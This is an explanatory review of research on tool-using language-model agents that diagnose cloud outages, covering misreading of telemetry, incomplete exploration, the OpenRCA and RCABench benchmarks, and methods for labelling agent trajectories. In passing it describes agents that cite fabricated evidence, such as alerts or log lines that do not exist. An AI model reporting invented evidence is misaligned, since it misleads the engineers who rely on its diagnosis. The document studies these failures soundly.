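# Misread data and incomplete exploration in tool-using language-model agents: recognising the failures, finding their source and reducing them

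## What the two failures are and where they have been measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by using tools. The model calls a tool, for example to query a database or run Python code, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it gives an answer. These agents can search data far too large for a model to read, but they often draw wrong conclusions from it. Two errors recur. The first is hallucinated data interpretation, or misreading for short, in which the agent has the relevant data but gives it a meaning that the values do not support. The second is incomplete exploration, in which the agent answers without querying available data relevant to the question.

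Both terms come from research on software outages. Kim, Park and colleagues examined 1,675 runs of an agent that diagnoses such outages (*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, 2026). They found both failures in most runs of all five language models they tested. They attributed the failures to the program around the models rather than to the models themselves, but later studies support this only in part.

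### The agent loop

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) used a classic design called ReAct for some of its experiments. In ReAct, the model first writes a thought, which states what it knows so far and what it still needs. It then writes an action, which names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the output to the model's prompt as an observation. The model reads the longer prompt and writes its next thought. The full record of thoughts, tool calls and outputs is called the trajectory of the run.

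*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, describes an agent's loop as a set of functions. The agent cannot see the true state of the world directly, so it keeps a belief *b* about it. At step *t*, with a goal *g*, it forms a plan *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), turns the plan into an action *a*ₜ = E(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ), and receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, which is a partial view of the state. It then computes a new belief *b*ₜ₊₁ from the observation, the action, its memory and the old belief. In this notation, a misreading is a belief update in which the observation is correct but the new belief does not follow from it. Incomplete exploration is a failure in the sequence of plans, where no plan included getting the observation that would have settled the question.

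The model only turns text into more text. Everything else belongs to the agent framework: the instructions in the prompt, the tools and the code that runs them, any division into roles, and the rule for when to stop. Papers use "harness", "scaffold", "framework" and "architecture" for much the same thing, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary meant to clear up this confusion. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and adds that any test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together. A wrong answer can therefore come from either the model or the harness, and a single run seldom shows which.

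### Root cause analysis and telemetry

Root cause analysis is the search for what started a failure in a software system. A large online service consists of many programs on many machines that call one another, so a fault in one of them spreads. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a full disk on one server. Every program on that server stops responding, and then programs elsewhere that rely on them fail too. Engineers usually see the later failures first and have to work back to the disk. A complete answer identifies which component failed, when and why.

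The evidence is telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. It comes in three forms:

- Metrics are numbers over time. In the sample rows that Xu and colleagues print, the processor use of a server called Tomcat03 reads 25.9, 29.4, 25.7, 25.5 and 26.0 over six minutes.
- Logs are lines of text with a time stamp. The printed samples are routine messages about memory clean-up, which is what most log lines look like even during an outage.
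- Traces record the path of a single request through the system. One sample request produced 24 rows across four components, and each row shows which call triggered it and how long it took.

Each form gives only a partial view. A metric can show that a disk is busy, but only a trace can show which services were waiting for it.

Both failures are unusually easy to see in root cause analysis. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) found that half an hour of telemetry from the systems they studied comes to roughly 2 GB. That is far more than fits in a model's prompt, so an agent has to choose what to query and will leave most of the data unread. Because symptoms appear far from their source, the most visible anomaly is often not the root cause. Graders also know the true cause, so they can check whether the data needed to identify it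 was available. Open-ended research has no such check because, as Anthropic notes, experts may disagree on whether a research report is comprehensive.

### The OpenRCA benchmark

Much of the evidence on the two agent failures comes from OpenRCA, Xu and colleagues' benchmark of 335 failures from three software systems.

| System | Failures | Distinct faulty components | Distinct reasons | Telemetry | Lines |
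|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom (no logs) | 51 | 15 | 5 | 17.6 GB | 154 million |
| Bank | 136 | 14 | 8 | 26.4 GB | 248 million |
| Market | 148 | 44 | 15 | 24.5 GB | 121 million |
| Total | 335 | 73 | 28 | 68.5 GB | 523 million |

The records come from the AIOps Challenge, a yearly competition in automated operations. Xu and colleagues began with 1,753 failure records from the three systems, cut the larger sets down to a similar size, and gave the remaining 412 to three experienced engineers. The engineers plotted the faulty component's telemetry for half an hour on either side of the recorded failure. They discarded a record if that component showed no clear anomaly, or if the anomaly began at a different time. They disagreed on only 8 of the 412. In the records they kept, the faulty component's own data shows the fault, so an agent that never queried that component explored incompletely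 and missed something it could have found. As Gopal and Krishnan point out, the labels give only the root cause and do not mark which other anomalies belong to the causal chain, so deciding whether a skipped metric was relevant takes judgement.

Each case gives the agent a 30-minute window and the number of failures in it. The agent must identify one, two or all three of the component, time and reason. The prompt lists every possible component and reason, and a time counts as correct if it is within a minute of the true one. The agent earns the point only if every requested element is right, and any other elements it gives don't affect the score. Random guessing would get the time right in 3.3% of cases, the component in 4.9% and the reason in 11.1%. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases and none of those that required all three elements. Scores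 have risen since. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the strongest result published before their own was 34 to 47%, depending on the system, from a framework that also receives a file of fault-handling rules.

Xu and colleagues also supplied an agent, which Kim and colleagues later used for their study. Its controller reads results and writes the next instruction in plain language, and its executor turns that instruction into Python code, runs the code on the telemetry and reports back. The framework instructs the controller to look for anomalies, then decide which of them are real faults, then locate the root cause, and to examine metrics first, then traces, then logs. The model decides when to stop. At every step, the controller fills in a field indicating whether the issue is resolved, and once it writes "True", the framework asks for the final answer.

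A model can rank first in one set-up and last in another. When Xu and colleagues put a sample of the telemetry directly in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of six models, at 6 to 7%. Inside the controller-executor agent it scored 2.7%, the lowest of four models. They traced the drop to Gemini rarely using error messages or empty results to repair its code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did use them, and its score rose from about 4 or 5% with the sampled telemetry to 11.3% in the agent.

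One of Claude's successful runs, on a Bank failure between 23:00 and 23:30 on 6 March 2021, illustrates the loop. The controller had the executor list all the metrics and keep the readings above each one's 95th percentile. It discarded isolated spikes as noise, which left two database servers and a server called Tomcat01. It then pulled the traces that involved these three and found that the most common chain of calls ended in Tomcat01 calling itself. Tomcat01's logs showed unstable connections and failed memory allocation, and the agent concluded that the server had suffered network packet loss. The labelled cause was network latency on Tomcat01. The answer scored as correct despite the wrong reason, because the question asked only for the component. Researchers cannot detect either failure from such a score, so they have to read the trajectories.

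### Telling the two failures from their neighbours

Kim and colleagues labelled trajectories with yes-or-no questions. They checked for misreading by asking "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?" and for incomplete exploration by asking "Did the agent skip a relevant KPI & Component?" A KPI, or key performance indicator, is a single metric such as processor use. In their typical example of incomplete exploration, an agent analyses only processor metrics and never queries the network, even though its prompt lists both.

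In the Tomcat03 readings, processor use stayed near 26 and reached 29.4 once. An agent that reported a processor overload from these numbers would be misreading them. An agent that correctly ruled out an overload, but then concluded that nothing was wrong with Tomcat03 without checking its disk or network, would have explored too little.

Several other errors look similar in a trajectory:

**Invented data.** Riddell and colleagues distinguish "fabricated evidence", where the agent cites an alert or log line that does not exist, from errors in interpreting a real metric. They use another label for an agent that imagines a tool's output and then treats it as fact. The practical test is to search the tool outputs for the value the agent cites. If the value is absent, the agent invented it. Kim and colleagues have no separate category for invention, so their count of misreadings may include some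 invented data.

**A symptom taken for the cause.** The agent reads an anomaly correctly but doesn't trace it back to its source. Xu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o had no tools and worked from telemetry in its prompt. When told to reason step by step about an outage in the Market system, it correctly listed slow responses in both the frontend and the product catalogue service. It then blamed the frontend, whose response times were about seven times as long, but the fault was in the catalogue. The same model had named the catalogue when it wasn't told to reason step by step.

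The executor's program may crash, or it may run but compute something other than what the controller requested. In the second case, the controller can reason sensibly about a result that it mistakes for the one it requested. Kim and colleagues call this "misattributed evidence". They use "misreading" only when the controller gets the data itself wrong.

**Running out of steps.** Agent frameworks cap the number of turns. A run that hits the cap also leaves relevant data unqueried, but the framework ended the run before the model stopped.

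The boundaries between failure categories are not sharp, and one run can carry several labels. Kim and colleagues count reliance on a single form of telemetry separately from incomplete exploration, but another team might well merge the two. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

### Other benchmarks, and one incident in full

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models, on the Market part of OpenRCA and on a second dataset called GAIA. They gave the models ready-made alerts instead of raw telemetry, to study reasoning separately from code writing and anomaly detection. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another benchmark for cloud diagnosis, documents agents that retrieved useful evidence but misinterpreted it or gave it too little weight. Other agents confirmed that services could reach one another but did not go on to check routing or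 configuration. The benchmark's analysis gives examples of these failures but does not estimate how common they are.

For *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 trajectories from nine frameworks on 500 incidents in the RCABench benchmark. They mapped the path each fault took from service to service. These maps show where an agent should have looked, which OpenRCA's labels do not, and so make omissions easier to judge. Lu and colleagues sort the causes of wrong diagnoses into evidence the agent never gathered, evidence it gathered but misread, and reasoning that no evidence supported.

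They describe an incident from another benchmark, AIOps 2025, that contains both failures. A disk fault injected on the storage node tidb-tikv-0 showed up only as tail latency downstream, meaning that the slowest requests to other services became slower. The agent, a general-purpose research framework called ThinkDepth.ai running the Doubao model, concluded that the fault was in the Ad service, whose readings are always noisy, and never looked at the storage tier.

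The agent misread noise from the Ad service. The noise was real, but it was a permanent condition and the agent took it for a sign of this incident. Lu and colleagues call this salience bias, which means trusting the loudest anomaly without asking whether it is a cause or a symptom. The agent's exploration was also incomplete, because it made no query about the disk that had failed. Lu and colleagues add that in the same run it did not compare its readings with a healthy period before the incident, drill down to individual units, or check that its proposed cause came before the symptom. It also abandoned one source of evidence after a tool returned an error or nothing, so at least part of the incomplete exploration may have started with a failed query.

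In this case, each failure reinforced the other. A comparison with the period before the incident could have shown that the Ad service was no noisier than usual, but the agent skipped that query and did not correct its misreading. Even a correct reading would only have ruled out the Ad service, because the evidence implicating tidb-tikv-0 was in data that the agent had not requested. With a safeguard that Lu and colleagues added to the framework, the agent went on to examine the storage tier and named the right node.

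## The study that traced both failures to the agent framework

The safeguard that led ThinkDepth.ai to the right storage node changed the agent framework, not the model, but one repaired run is weak evidence about frameworks in general. Kim and colleagues made the general claim in February 2026, when they attributed both failures to the architecture their five models shared. Their workshop version, published in March, kept the data and the numbers but replaced "architecture" with "agent framework". If they are right, a team whose agent misreads its data should redesign the framework before paying for a better model.

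### A controller that reads only summaries

Kim and colleagues tested the controller-executor agent that Xu and colleagues supply with OpenRCA. They describe a design in which the controller receives only the executor's prose summary, not the code or the raw output, and the executor receives the controller's instruction without the reasoning behind it.

The study traces three kinds of communication failure to the split between controller and executor. In an instruction-code mismatch, the executor writes code that answers a different question from the one the controller asked. In misattributed evidence, the controller accepts the summary of that code's result without checking it, and treats it as the answer to the original question. In meaningless repetition, the controller does not detect that an instruction has already failed and sends it again.

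*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that the released executor also discards any output above 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models process) after two tries. Luna, a model that tends to print whole tables, lost 16% of its executor steps this way. Another model, Haiku, lost only 3% but scored just as low.

### The runs and the model judge

The five models cover several providers and price levels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from major laboratories, Solar Pro 2 is a compact model, and GPT-OSS 120B has weights that anyone can download. Each model attempted all 335 OpenRCA cases, for a total of 1,675 runs averaging 11.1 steps. Together, the runs took 610 hours, used 1.38 billion tokens and cost an estimated $1,394, or about 22 minutes and 83 cents per run.

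That is too much text for a few people to read, so Kim and colleagues gave the trajectories to a model judge, Claude Opus 4.5 running in the coding tool Claude Code. The judge first described whatever had gone wrong in its own words. The researchers merged these descriptions into 12 failure types, then ran the judge again with one yes-or-no question for each type. They used narrow questions to reduce bias and make the labels easier to reproduce. Seven types concern reasoning within one role, three concern communication between the roles, and two concern the computing environment.

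They also say they verified every classification before including it in the final taxonomy. It is unclear whether someone checked every label on all 1,675 runs or only the examples used to define the 12 types. They do not report how often the human checkers disagreed with the judge.

A run receives every label that applies to it, so the percentages for one model add up to more than 100. Each reasoning-failure label is applied only once per run, so an agent that misreads one table counts the same as one that misreads ten. Models with similar rates can therefore make very different numbers of errors.

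### What the labels showed

The failure rates in this table are shares of runs. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model answered perfectly. Kim and colleagues describe a perfect answer as one that correctly identifies the component, time and reason, although many OpenRCA cases ask for only one or two of these.

| Model | Perfect accuracy | Misreading | Incomplete exploration | Code errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
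| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.4% | 69.3% | 57.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.9% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 13.4% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 5.7% | 72.8% | 53.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| All runs | 7.5% | 71.2% | 63.9% | 27.2% |

The judge found a misreading in 1,193 of the 1,675 runs and incomplete exploration in 1,071. Kim and colleagues do not report the overlap, but these counts imply that at least 589 runs must contain both.

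The other reasoning failures were less common. In 39.9% of runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause, usually by settling on the first anomaly it found. In 26.9%, it relied on a single type of telemetry, mostly metrics, even though logs or traces were available. It analysed the wrong time window in 23.3% and failed to check its finding against another source in 18.6%.

Code errors varied widely between models. The judge found them in 6 of Gemini's runs and 220 of Claude's, so Kim and colleagues treat the ability to write working code as something that sets models apart. Xu and colleagues had seen the opposite result for Gemini in the same framework, where the older Gemini 1.5 Pro came last because it seldom repaired its code. Working code was not enough for a correct diagnosis, however. GPT-OSS 120B and Solar Pro 2 had far fewer runs with code errors than GPT-5 mini but still solved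 fewer cases.

Kim and colleagues counted communication failures per step instead of per run. Instruction-code mismatches affected 18.8% of steps overall, ranging from 0.5% for Gemini to 25.5% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini repeated failed instructions in 17.6% of its steps, while Gemini and Solar never did. Misattributed evidence affected 3.4% of steps. These percentages and their underlying counts imply a total of about 2,150 steps, but 1,675 runs averaging 11.1 steps would contain about 18,600. The communication figures therefore seem to come from a sample of the runs, and Kim and colleagues do not explain how they drew it.

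### From a shared framework to a cause

The central inference takes up one sentence of the paper. Written out, it runs:

1. The five models differ in provider, capability and cost.
2. All five worked in the same framework.
3. All five misread data in more than 66% of runs and explored incompletely in more than 53%.
4. So the shared framework is the main bottleneck, and not the limitations of any individual model.

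A quirk in one company's training could hardly explain a failure that occurs in most runs of five models from four companies. But the runs had much else in common besides the framework that could plausibly have caused the failure, so the results don't establish that the framework was responsible.

The five models also shared a benchmark, OpenRCA. Kim and colleagues trace one of the common failures, the wrong time window, mainly to a time-zone mismatch in the benchmark's data. All five models made this error, in 14 to 34% of runs, and its source was largely outside both the models and the framework. Missing data is a less likely explanation for the two main failures. When Gopal and Krishnan audited 70 cases from the Market system, they found anomalous metric readings for the true component in 69. Their audit started from the correct answer, so it shows that a signal existed but not whether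 an agent could have distinguished it from the other anomalies in the same half hour.

All the runs also had the same judge, Claude Opus 4.5. If it answers "yes" too readily when asked whether an agent misinterpreted its data, every model will have a high misreading rate whatever framework it works in. The judge could inflate the rate of skipped metrics in the same way, because an agent with hundreds of metrics to choose from always skips some that a critic could call relevant.

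Finally, developers train all of the models first to produce likely text and then to give helpful answers, which could make them all tend to turn ambiguous numbers into a coherent story. A weakness common to all current language models would produce the same results as a fault in the framework.

A little algebra shows why no further analysis of the 1,675 runs can settle the matter. Suppose that the failure rate of model *m* in framework *f* is a simple sum:

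*y*(*m*, *f*) = μ + α(*m*) + β(*f*)

Here μ stands for everything common to all the runs, such as the benchmark, the judge and behaviour shared by language models. α(*m*) is what the particular model adds, and β(*f*) is what the framework adds. Kim and colleagues measured *y* for five models and one framework. Subtracting one model's rate from another's cancels μ and β(*f*), leaving only the difference between the models. The design therefore cannot measure β(*f*), which is what the conclusion is about.

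Only testing a second framework on the same cases could show whether the framework caused the failures, and the study tested just one. Lu and colleagues describe it as a diagnosis of a single architecture across multiple models. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later varied both the framework and the models. Replacing the framework raised the accuracy of two newer models on OpenRCA from about 13% to between 41% and 44%. Yet of the cases that at least one model still failed, both failed 81% to 87%, depending on the system. So the framework clearly affected accuracy, but the models still shared most of their failures with the new one, which means a shared failure need not come from the framework.

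The third premise also needs a qualification, because the rates are high but vary between models. Misreading rates span 12.6 percentage points, and incomplete exploration rates span 19.8. A chi-squared test on the published counts, treating the runs as independent, gives a probability of about 0.001 that chance alone would spread the misreading rates this widely, and a far smaller probability for incomplete exploration. Some of the variation therefore comes from differences between the models.

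### Ranking the five models

Kim and colleagues write that the two failures persist "regardless of capability tier". Their tiers reflect provider, general capability and price, which predict little about results on this benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4 came last and GPT-5 mini came second. Benchmark accuracy measures a model's capability at this task more directly, and the two failures relate to accuracy in different ways.

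Ranking the models from most to least accurate gives almost the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest misreading rate, with only GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS 120B swapping places. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and misreading rate is −0.9, where −1 means that one always falls as the other rises and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and the rate of incomplete exploration is −0.1. Gemini, the most accurate model, has the second-highest rate of incomplete exploration, while Solar has the lowest rate and the second-lowest accuracy.

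On this evidence, better models misread data less but do not explore more completely. The evidence is weak because it covers only five models. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 10 give a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, so a correlation this strong would arise by chance one time in twelve. GPT-5 mini ranks above GPT-OSS 120B by only five solved cases, 28 to 23.

Part of the correlation may also arise because a model that solves more cases has fewer wrong runs in which a misreading could occur. If every misreading occurred in a wrong run, the misreading rates among those runs would be between 72 and 83%, and the correlation with accuracy would weaken to −0.6. There are too few data points to show that the model causes misreading, but they don't support the idea that model strength makes no difference to it.

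### Two changes to the prompt

Kim and colleagues then changed parts of the framework to see which failures this affected. They first tested two versions of the controller's prompt on 70 Bank cases, using Claude Sonnet 4 because it had the lowest accuracy.

One version used a template that required the controller to state a hypothesis for each category of metric, so that it could not skip the network or memory metrics. The other described the common failures and gave the agent instructions for avoiding them, such as not accepting the first anomaly as the root cause.

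The template widened Claude's search to categories it had previously ignored, such as memory use, and Claude reached the relevant data. It then misread that data about as often as before. When the prompt included the list of failures, Claude acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same errors of interpretation. Neither the template nor the list meaningfully improved the diagnoses.

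This is the study's most informative result on how the two failures differ, because the prompts changed while the model stayed the same. Prompts are part of the framework, so a framework change affected incomplete exploration but not misreading. The result is hard to assess, though, because Kim and colleagues give no before-and-after rates for either failure.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is weaker evidence. At its rate on the full Bank set, Claude would have got about 3 of the 70 cases right without any change. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if Claude had got about 11 right with the new prompt. Claude also had code errors in two thirds of its runs in the main experiment, so an agent with a better plan could still have failed to carry it out.

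### Passing code and raw output between the roles

Kim and colleagues next expanded the information that the executor and controller exchanged. In the enriched version, the executor returned its Python code and complete output, including any error messages, along with the prose summary. It received the controller's full analysis, part of the previous output and the overall goal. The researchers compared the two versions using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Solar Pro 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

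Communication failures per step fell for all four models, by about 15 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-5 mini. They fell because the controller could read the code and the actual error messages, so it could detect code that answered the wrong question and avoid repeating an instruction that had failed. The totals cover more than communication failures, because the chart of these rates also includes "Logical/Reasoning Error", which is not among the 12 failure types.

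Each step used about a quarter more tokens, but runs shortened from 11.9 steps to 9.2. Total token use hardly changed, and execution time fell by 22%.

The gains in accuracy were tiny. The percentages imply a test set of 41 Bank cases:

| Model | Correct with summaries only | Correct with code and raw output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
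| Solar Pro 2 | 2 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

Kim and colleagues say that Claude also improved, but they don't give its counts. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.49 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for Gemini and 1.0 for Solar. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. When the three models are pooled, correct answers rise from 3 to 8 out of 123, with a p-value of about 0.22. A paired test is also possible because each model faced the same cases twice. It gives a p-value of 0.06 on the most favourable assumption, that the models solved every case they had solved before and five more. The change may well have helped, but these counts are not enough to establish that it did.

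Gemini's starting point is also oddly low. In the main experiment it solved 27 of the 136 Bank cases, so it should have solved about eight of a random 41, but it solved only one. A random sample would give a result that low about 3 times in 10,000. The 41 cases may have been unusually hard, the conditions may have differed, or Gemini's results may vary greatly from run to run. Even with the enriched exchange, it solved 7.3% of the 41 cases, well below the 19.9% it reached on the full Bank set with summaries alone.

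A controller that reads only prose summaries could misread the data because a summary dropped a number or described it badly. The framework would then be the cause, and giving the controller the raw output is the natural way to test this. Kim and colleagues ran that test but did not report how often the agents then misread data or explored incompletely, which is the larger problem for tracing misreading to its source. The reported fall of 15 points concerns communication failures, so it is not evidence that either of the two main failures became rarer.

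### Memory crashes

The study's clearest example of a framework fault is a minor one, running out of memory. The executor's Python session keeps its variables, but the agent has no information about what is already in memory. It sometimes loads the same large dataset twice, and in 2 of 41 Bank cases the run crashed for lack of memory. Kim and colleagues added a program that monitors memory use. When use passes a threshold, the program stops the code, warns the controller and restarts the session so that the executor can try code that uses less memory. The crashes they had seen then disappeared across all models and systems. Because they changed the framework and kept the same models, this result supports tracing the crashes to the framework. They would need to show a similar result to trace misreading to it.

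Runs that used up their allowed steps are harder to classify. They made up 4.1% of all runs, 10.4% of GPT-5 mini's and none of Solar's. Kim and colleagues point out that a run can use up its steps because the agent is inefficient or because it explores unusually thoroughly, and that telling these apart would require analysing steps and coverage together.

### Two accounts of misreading

Kim and colleagues link misreading to the known tendency of language models to generate plausible narratives, and after the prompt experiment they call it "a structural property of the generation process". Both remarks attribute misreading to the way models produce text, but in their conclusion they attribute it to the framework.

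The two accounts are compatible only if "originates from the framework" is meant in a weaker sense, such as that the framework let through an error the model made. Kim and colleagues propose modules that would check the agent's interpretation against the raw data, which could catch misreadings whatever their cause. On this reading, the framework is the place to apply a remedy, but this doesn't show that the framework causes the misreading, or that a model less prone to misreading would do no better in the same framework.

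If the two-role design causes misreading, a simpler framework with one role and direct access to the output should reduce it without a checker. If the cause is a general weakness of language models, the simpler framework will help little, and a checker that is itself a language model may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested neither a checker nor a single-role framework.

### Newer models in the same framework

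All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. *CORE-Agent*, a leaderboard page hosted at Princeton, dates the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to March, Claude Sonnet 4 to May and GPT-OSS 120B to August. The five models' scores come from an early generation of agents, and the claim about the bottleneck has to be checked against later ones.

Newer results suggest that the framework was not the main limit on accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports OpenRCA results using "the author's agent harness", apparently the framework that Kim and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12.9% of the cases, Opus 4.5 26.9% and Opus 4.6 34.9%, nearly three times the best score in the 2026 study. Gopal and Krishnan ran the OpenRCA agent with GPT-5.2, and it solved about 22% of cases overall, calculated from their results for each system. They still saw it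 skip available files and settle on the first anomaly it found. Neither group measured how often these newer models misread the data, so their results don't show which failures became rarer.

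## Recognising and counting the two failures in an agent's record

Finding out which failures became rarer in the newer models requires labelling the models' trajectories. Kim and colleagues labelled trajectories by asking a model judge yes-or-no questions. Lu and colleagues used a slower procedure that first establishes what the agent should have found.

The labeller first writes down the evidence that a sound answer needs, then lists what the agent queried and what came back, and finally compares the agent's statements with the returned data. The second step exposes incomplete exploration and the third exposes misreading. The order matters because a wrong diagnosis usually comes with a fluent explanation, and a labeller who reads that explanation first may look only where the agent looked.

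### Mapping where the evidence lies

RCABench suits this procedure because its builders injected every fault into TrainTicket, a demonstration ticket-booking system, so they know which service they broke and when. The benchmark labels only the root cause, not how the fault spread. Lu and colleagues drew 500 of its 1,430 cases at random and reconstructed each fault's route from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. They used the injection records, the telemetry from before and after each injection, and a fixed map of which services call which.

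The result for each case is a graph *G*\* = (*V*\*, *E*\*), where *V*\* is the set of services that the fault affected and *E*\* is the set of directed links along which it spread, either through a call or through a shared resource. Each link must be supported by an abnormal trace, a shift in a metric or a log line from the fault window. From these graphs, the researchers specified the queries that would confirm each service and link. A sound diagnosis needs enough evidence for one complete path from symptom to cause, so an agent does not need to investigate a second path.

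They then cut each trajectory into rounds of thought, action and result. Four of the nine frameworks query the telemetry in SQL, a database language, so a program could parse their queries and tag each one with features such as the time window and level of detail of the data requested. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled all 92,501 queries by purpose, such as following a trace or probing a resource. It had to base its labels on the query and the returned data, not on the agent's account of what it was doing. Tags like these make some omissions easy to spot, such as when an agent had no baseline because none of its queries covered a normal period.

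An agent can reach a component without examining it. In one run that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent reached the faulty service in steps 37 to 40 but did not read its metrics. It then went back to recheck the symptom and blamed the service that showed it. A labeller who asked only whether the agent had skipped the faulty service would have recorded no omission.

The researchers also recorded whether the agent acted in each round on the relevant evidence from the previous round. This catches a case that fits neither failure, in which the agent receives the decisive reading and does not misdescribe it, but does not use it.

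### The codebook

To build their list of failure codes, two of the researchers read failed trajectories and noted recurring faults until the list stopped changing. They then coded all 154 wrong runs of the ThinkDepth.ai framework. A language model helped them retrieve evidence, but they checked every code by hand against the query and its result. The finished codebook has twelve codes, nine of which concern the handling of specific evidence:

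| Family | Code | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Baseline gap | No comparison with a healthy period before the incident |
| Omission | Edge untested | A claim that the fault passed between two services, with no look at the traces of calls between them |
| Omission | Resource gap | No query about the resources or restarts of a specific, named component |
| Omission | Ranking gap | No check of whether similar components show the same anomaly |
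| Omission | Granularity gap | No query at a finer level, such as one running copy of a service |
| Omission | Timing gap | No check that the proposed cause came before the symptom |
| Misreading | Silence as health | Missing or flat data taken as a sign that a component is healthy |
| Misreading | Salience bias | The loudest anomaly taken as the cause, without asking whether it is a symptom |
| Misreading | Semantics misread | A reading assigned to the wrong end of a call, which reverses the direction of the fault |

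An agent can easily mistake silence for health, because a crashed program writes no error messages. If the agent counts errors per service, it will find zero for the one that has stopped and may rule it out. *Cloud-OpsBench* documents the same mistake in agents that treated an absent program, or a lack of logs from a failed component, as no evidence.

The semantics code covers confusion between the caller and the callee. When service A calls service B and waits four seconds for a reply, A's record of the call shows four seconds. An agent that mistakes this wait for time A spent working will blame A, although B was slow.

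The families overlap more than the table shows. For example, the agent that blamed the noisy Ad service received both the baseline-gap and salience-bias codes for what was largely one error. The three remaining codes form a family that Lu and colleagues call general reasoning: keeping an early hypothesis despite later evidence, inventing a causal state outside the permitted list, and abandoning a source of evidence after a failed or empty query. The last leaves relevant data unqueried, so a count of incomplete exploration should include it, even though Lu and colleagues classify it as general reasoning. Their misreading family is also broader than Kim and colleagues' because it includes salience bias, while Kim and colleagues count mistaking a symptom for a cause separately from misreading.

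### Auditing a run with the answer in hand

The OpenRCA cases, like most real outages, have no map of how the fault spread. Gopal and Krishnan used a second agent, an auditing agent, to check whether the evidence for the right answer had been available. Their diagnosing agent works from a table of anomalous readings, which ordinary software extracts in advance by applying a threshold to each metric. The auditing agent receives the correct answer, the diagnosing agent's full reasoning and all the extracted anomalies for the true component, and it can request logs and traces. It then tries to build a chain of evidence leading to the correct answer.

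The auditor marks each link in the chain as A if the diagnosing agent had retrieved the evidence, or A\* if the evidence was in the extracted data but missing from the agent's output. It then gives separate verdicts on the component, the reason and the time. A wrong element is a Reasoning Gap if the signal was available in either form, and Data Ambiguity if no source within the auditor's reach contained it. These are its verdicts on 70 cases from one of the two Market deployments:

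| Element of the answer | Correct | Reasoning Gap | Data Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, the signal was available for 120 of the 130 wrong elements. But the counts don't separate misreading from incomplete exploration, because a Reasoning Gap can be based on either A or A\* evidence.

Two of the worked cases show the difference. In one, the true cause was network latency in cartservice. The agent had retrieved readings showing that the service's response time had risen by 1,977%, but dismissed them as mostly a symptom and blamed a server whose anomalies were larger and began earlier. In the other, the shipping service was overloaded with disk reads. The extracted data recorded 8,338 read operations and 2,410 MB for it, but the agent summarised these as "very large fs reads". It gave exact figures only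 for the checkout service (431 operations and 15.5 MB), then blamed that service without comparing the two sets of figures.

An auditor who already knows the answer is more likely to find a Reasoning Gap, because almost any anomaly on the true component can be fitted into a chain that leads to that answer. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this bias and treat their count of Data Ambiguity as a lower bound.

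Two of their other results suggest that the bias could be large. In 26 of the 70 cases, the half-hour window also contains a second injected fault, so other components have genuine anomalies too. When they ranked components by largest anomaly, searching only the type of metric where the fault was known to lie, the true component came first in only 25.7% of cases and in the top three in 64.3%, so a real signal on the right component is often not enough to single it out.

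The auditor can also err in the other direction. In the one case where it found Data Ambiguity in every element, the true fault was packet retransmission affecting cartservice. Cartservice had 253 anomalous readings, but none concerned retransmission. The extraction software had applied a single retransmission threshold to the whole cluster, and the machines hosting cartservice never crossed it, so the software filtered out any weaker signal they recorded. The auditor's verdict therefore applies to the extracted table, not to the original telemetry.

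Two site reliability engineers, who keep such services running, checked 30 verdicts: all ten for Data Ambiguity and a random 20 for Reasoning Gaps. Agreement was fairly good. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.63 between the engineers, and 0.70 and 0.92 between each engineer and the auditor. But the engineers had also seen the correct answer, so their agreement doesn't test for the bias. A better test would be to give the auditor a plausible wrong answer and count how often it still builds a convincing chain.

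### Right answers on incomplete evidence

An agent can also skip decisive evidence and still name the right cause. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this "keyword luck". In its AIOps 2025 dataset, an agent's score depends on both the component it names and the key evidence its reasoning covers.

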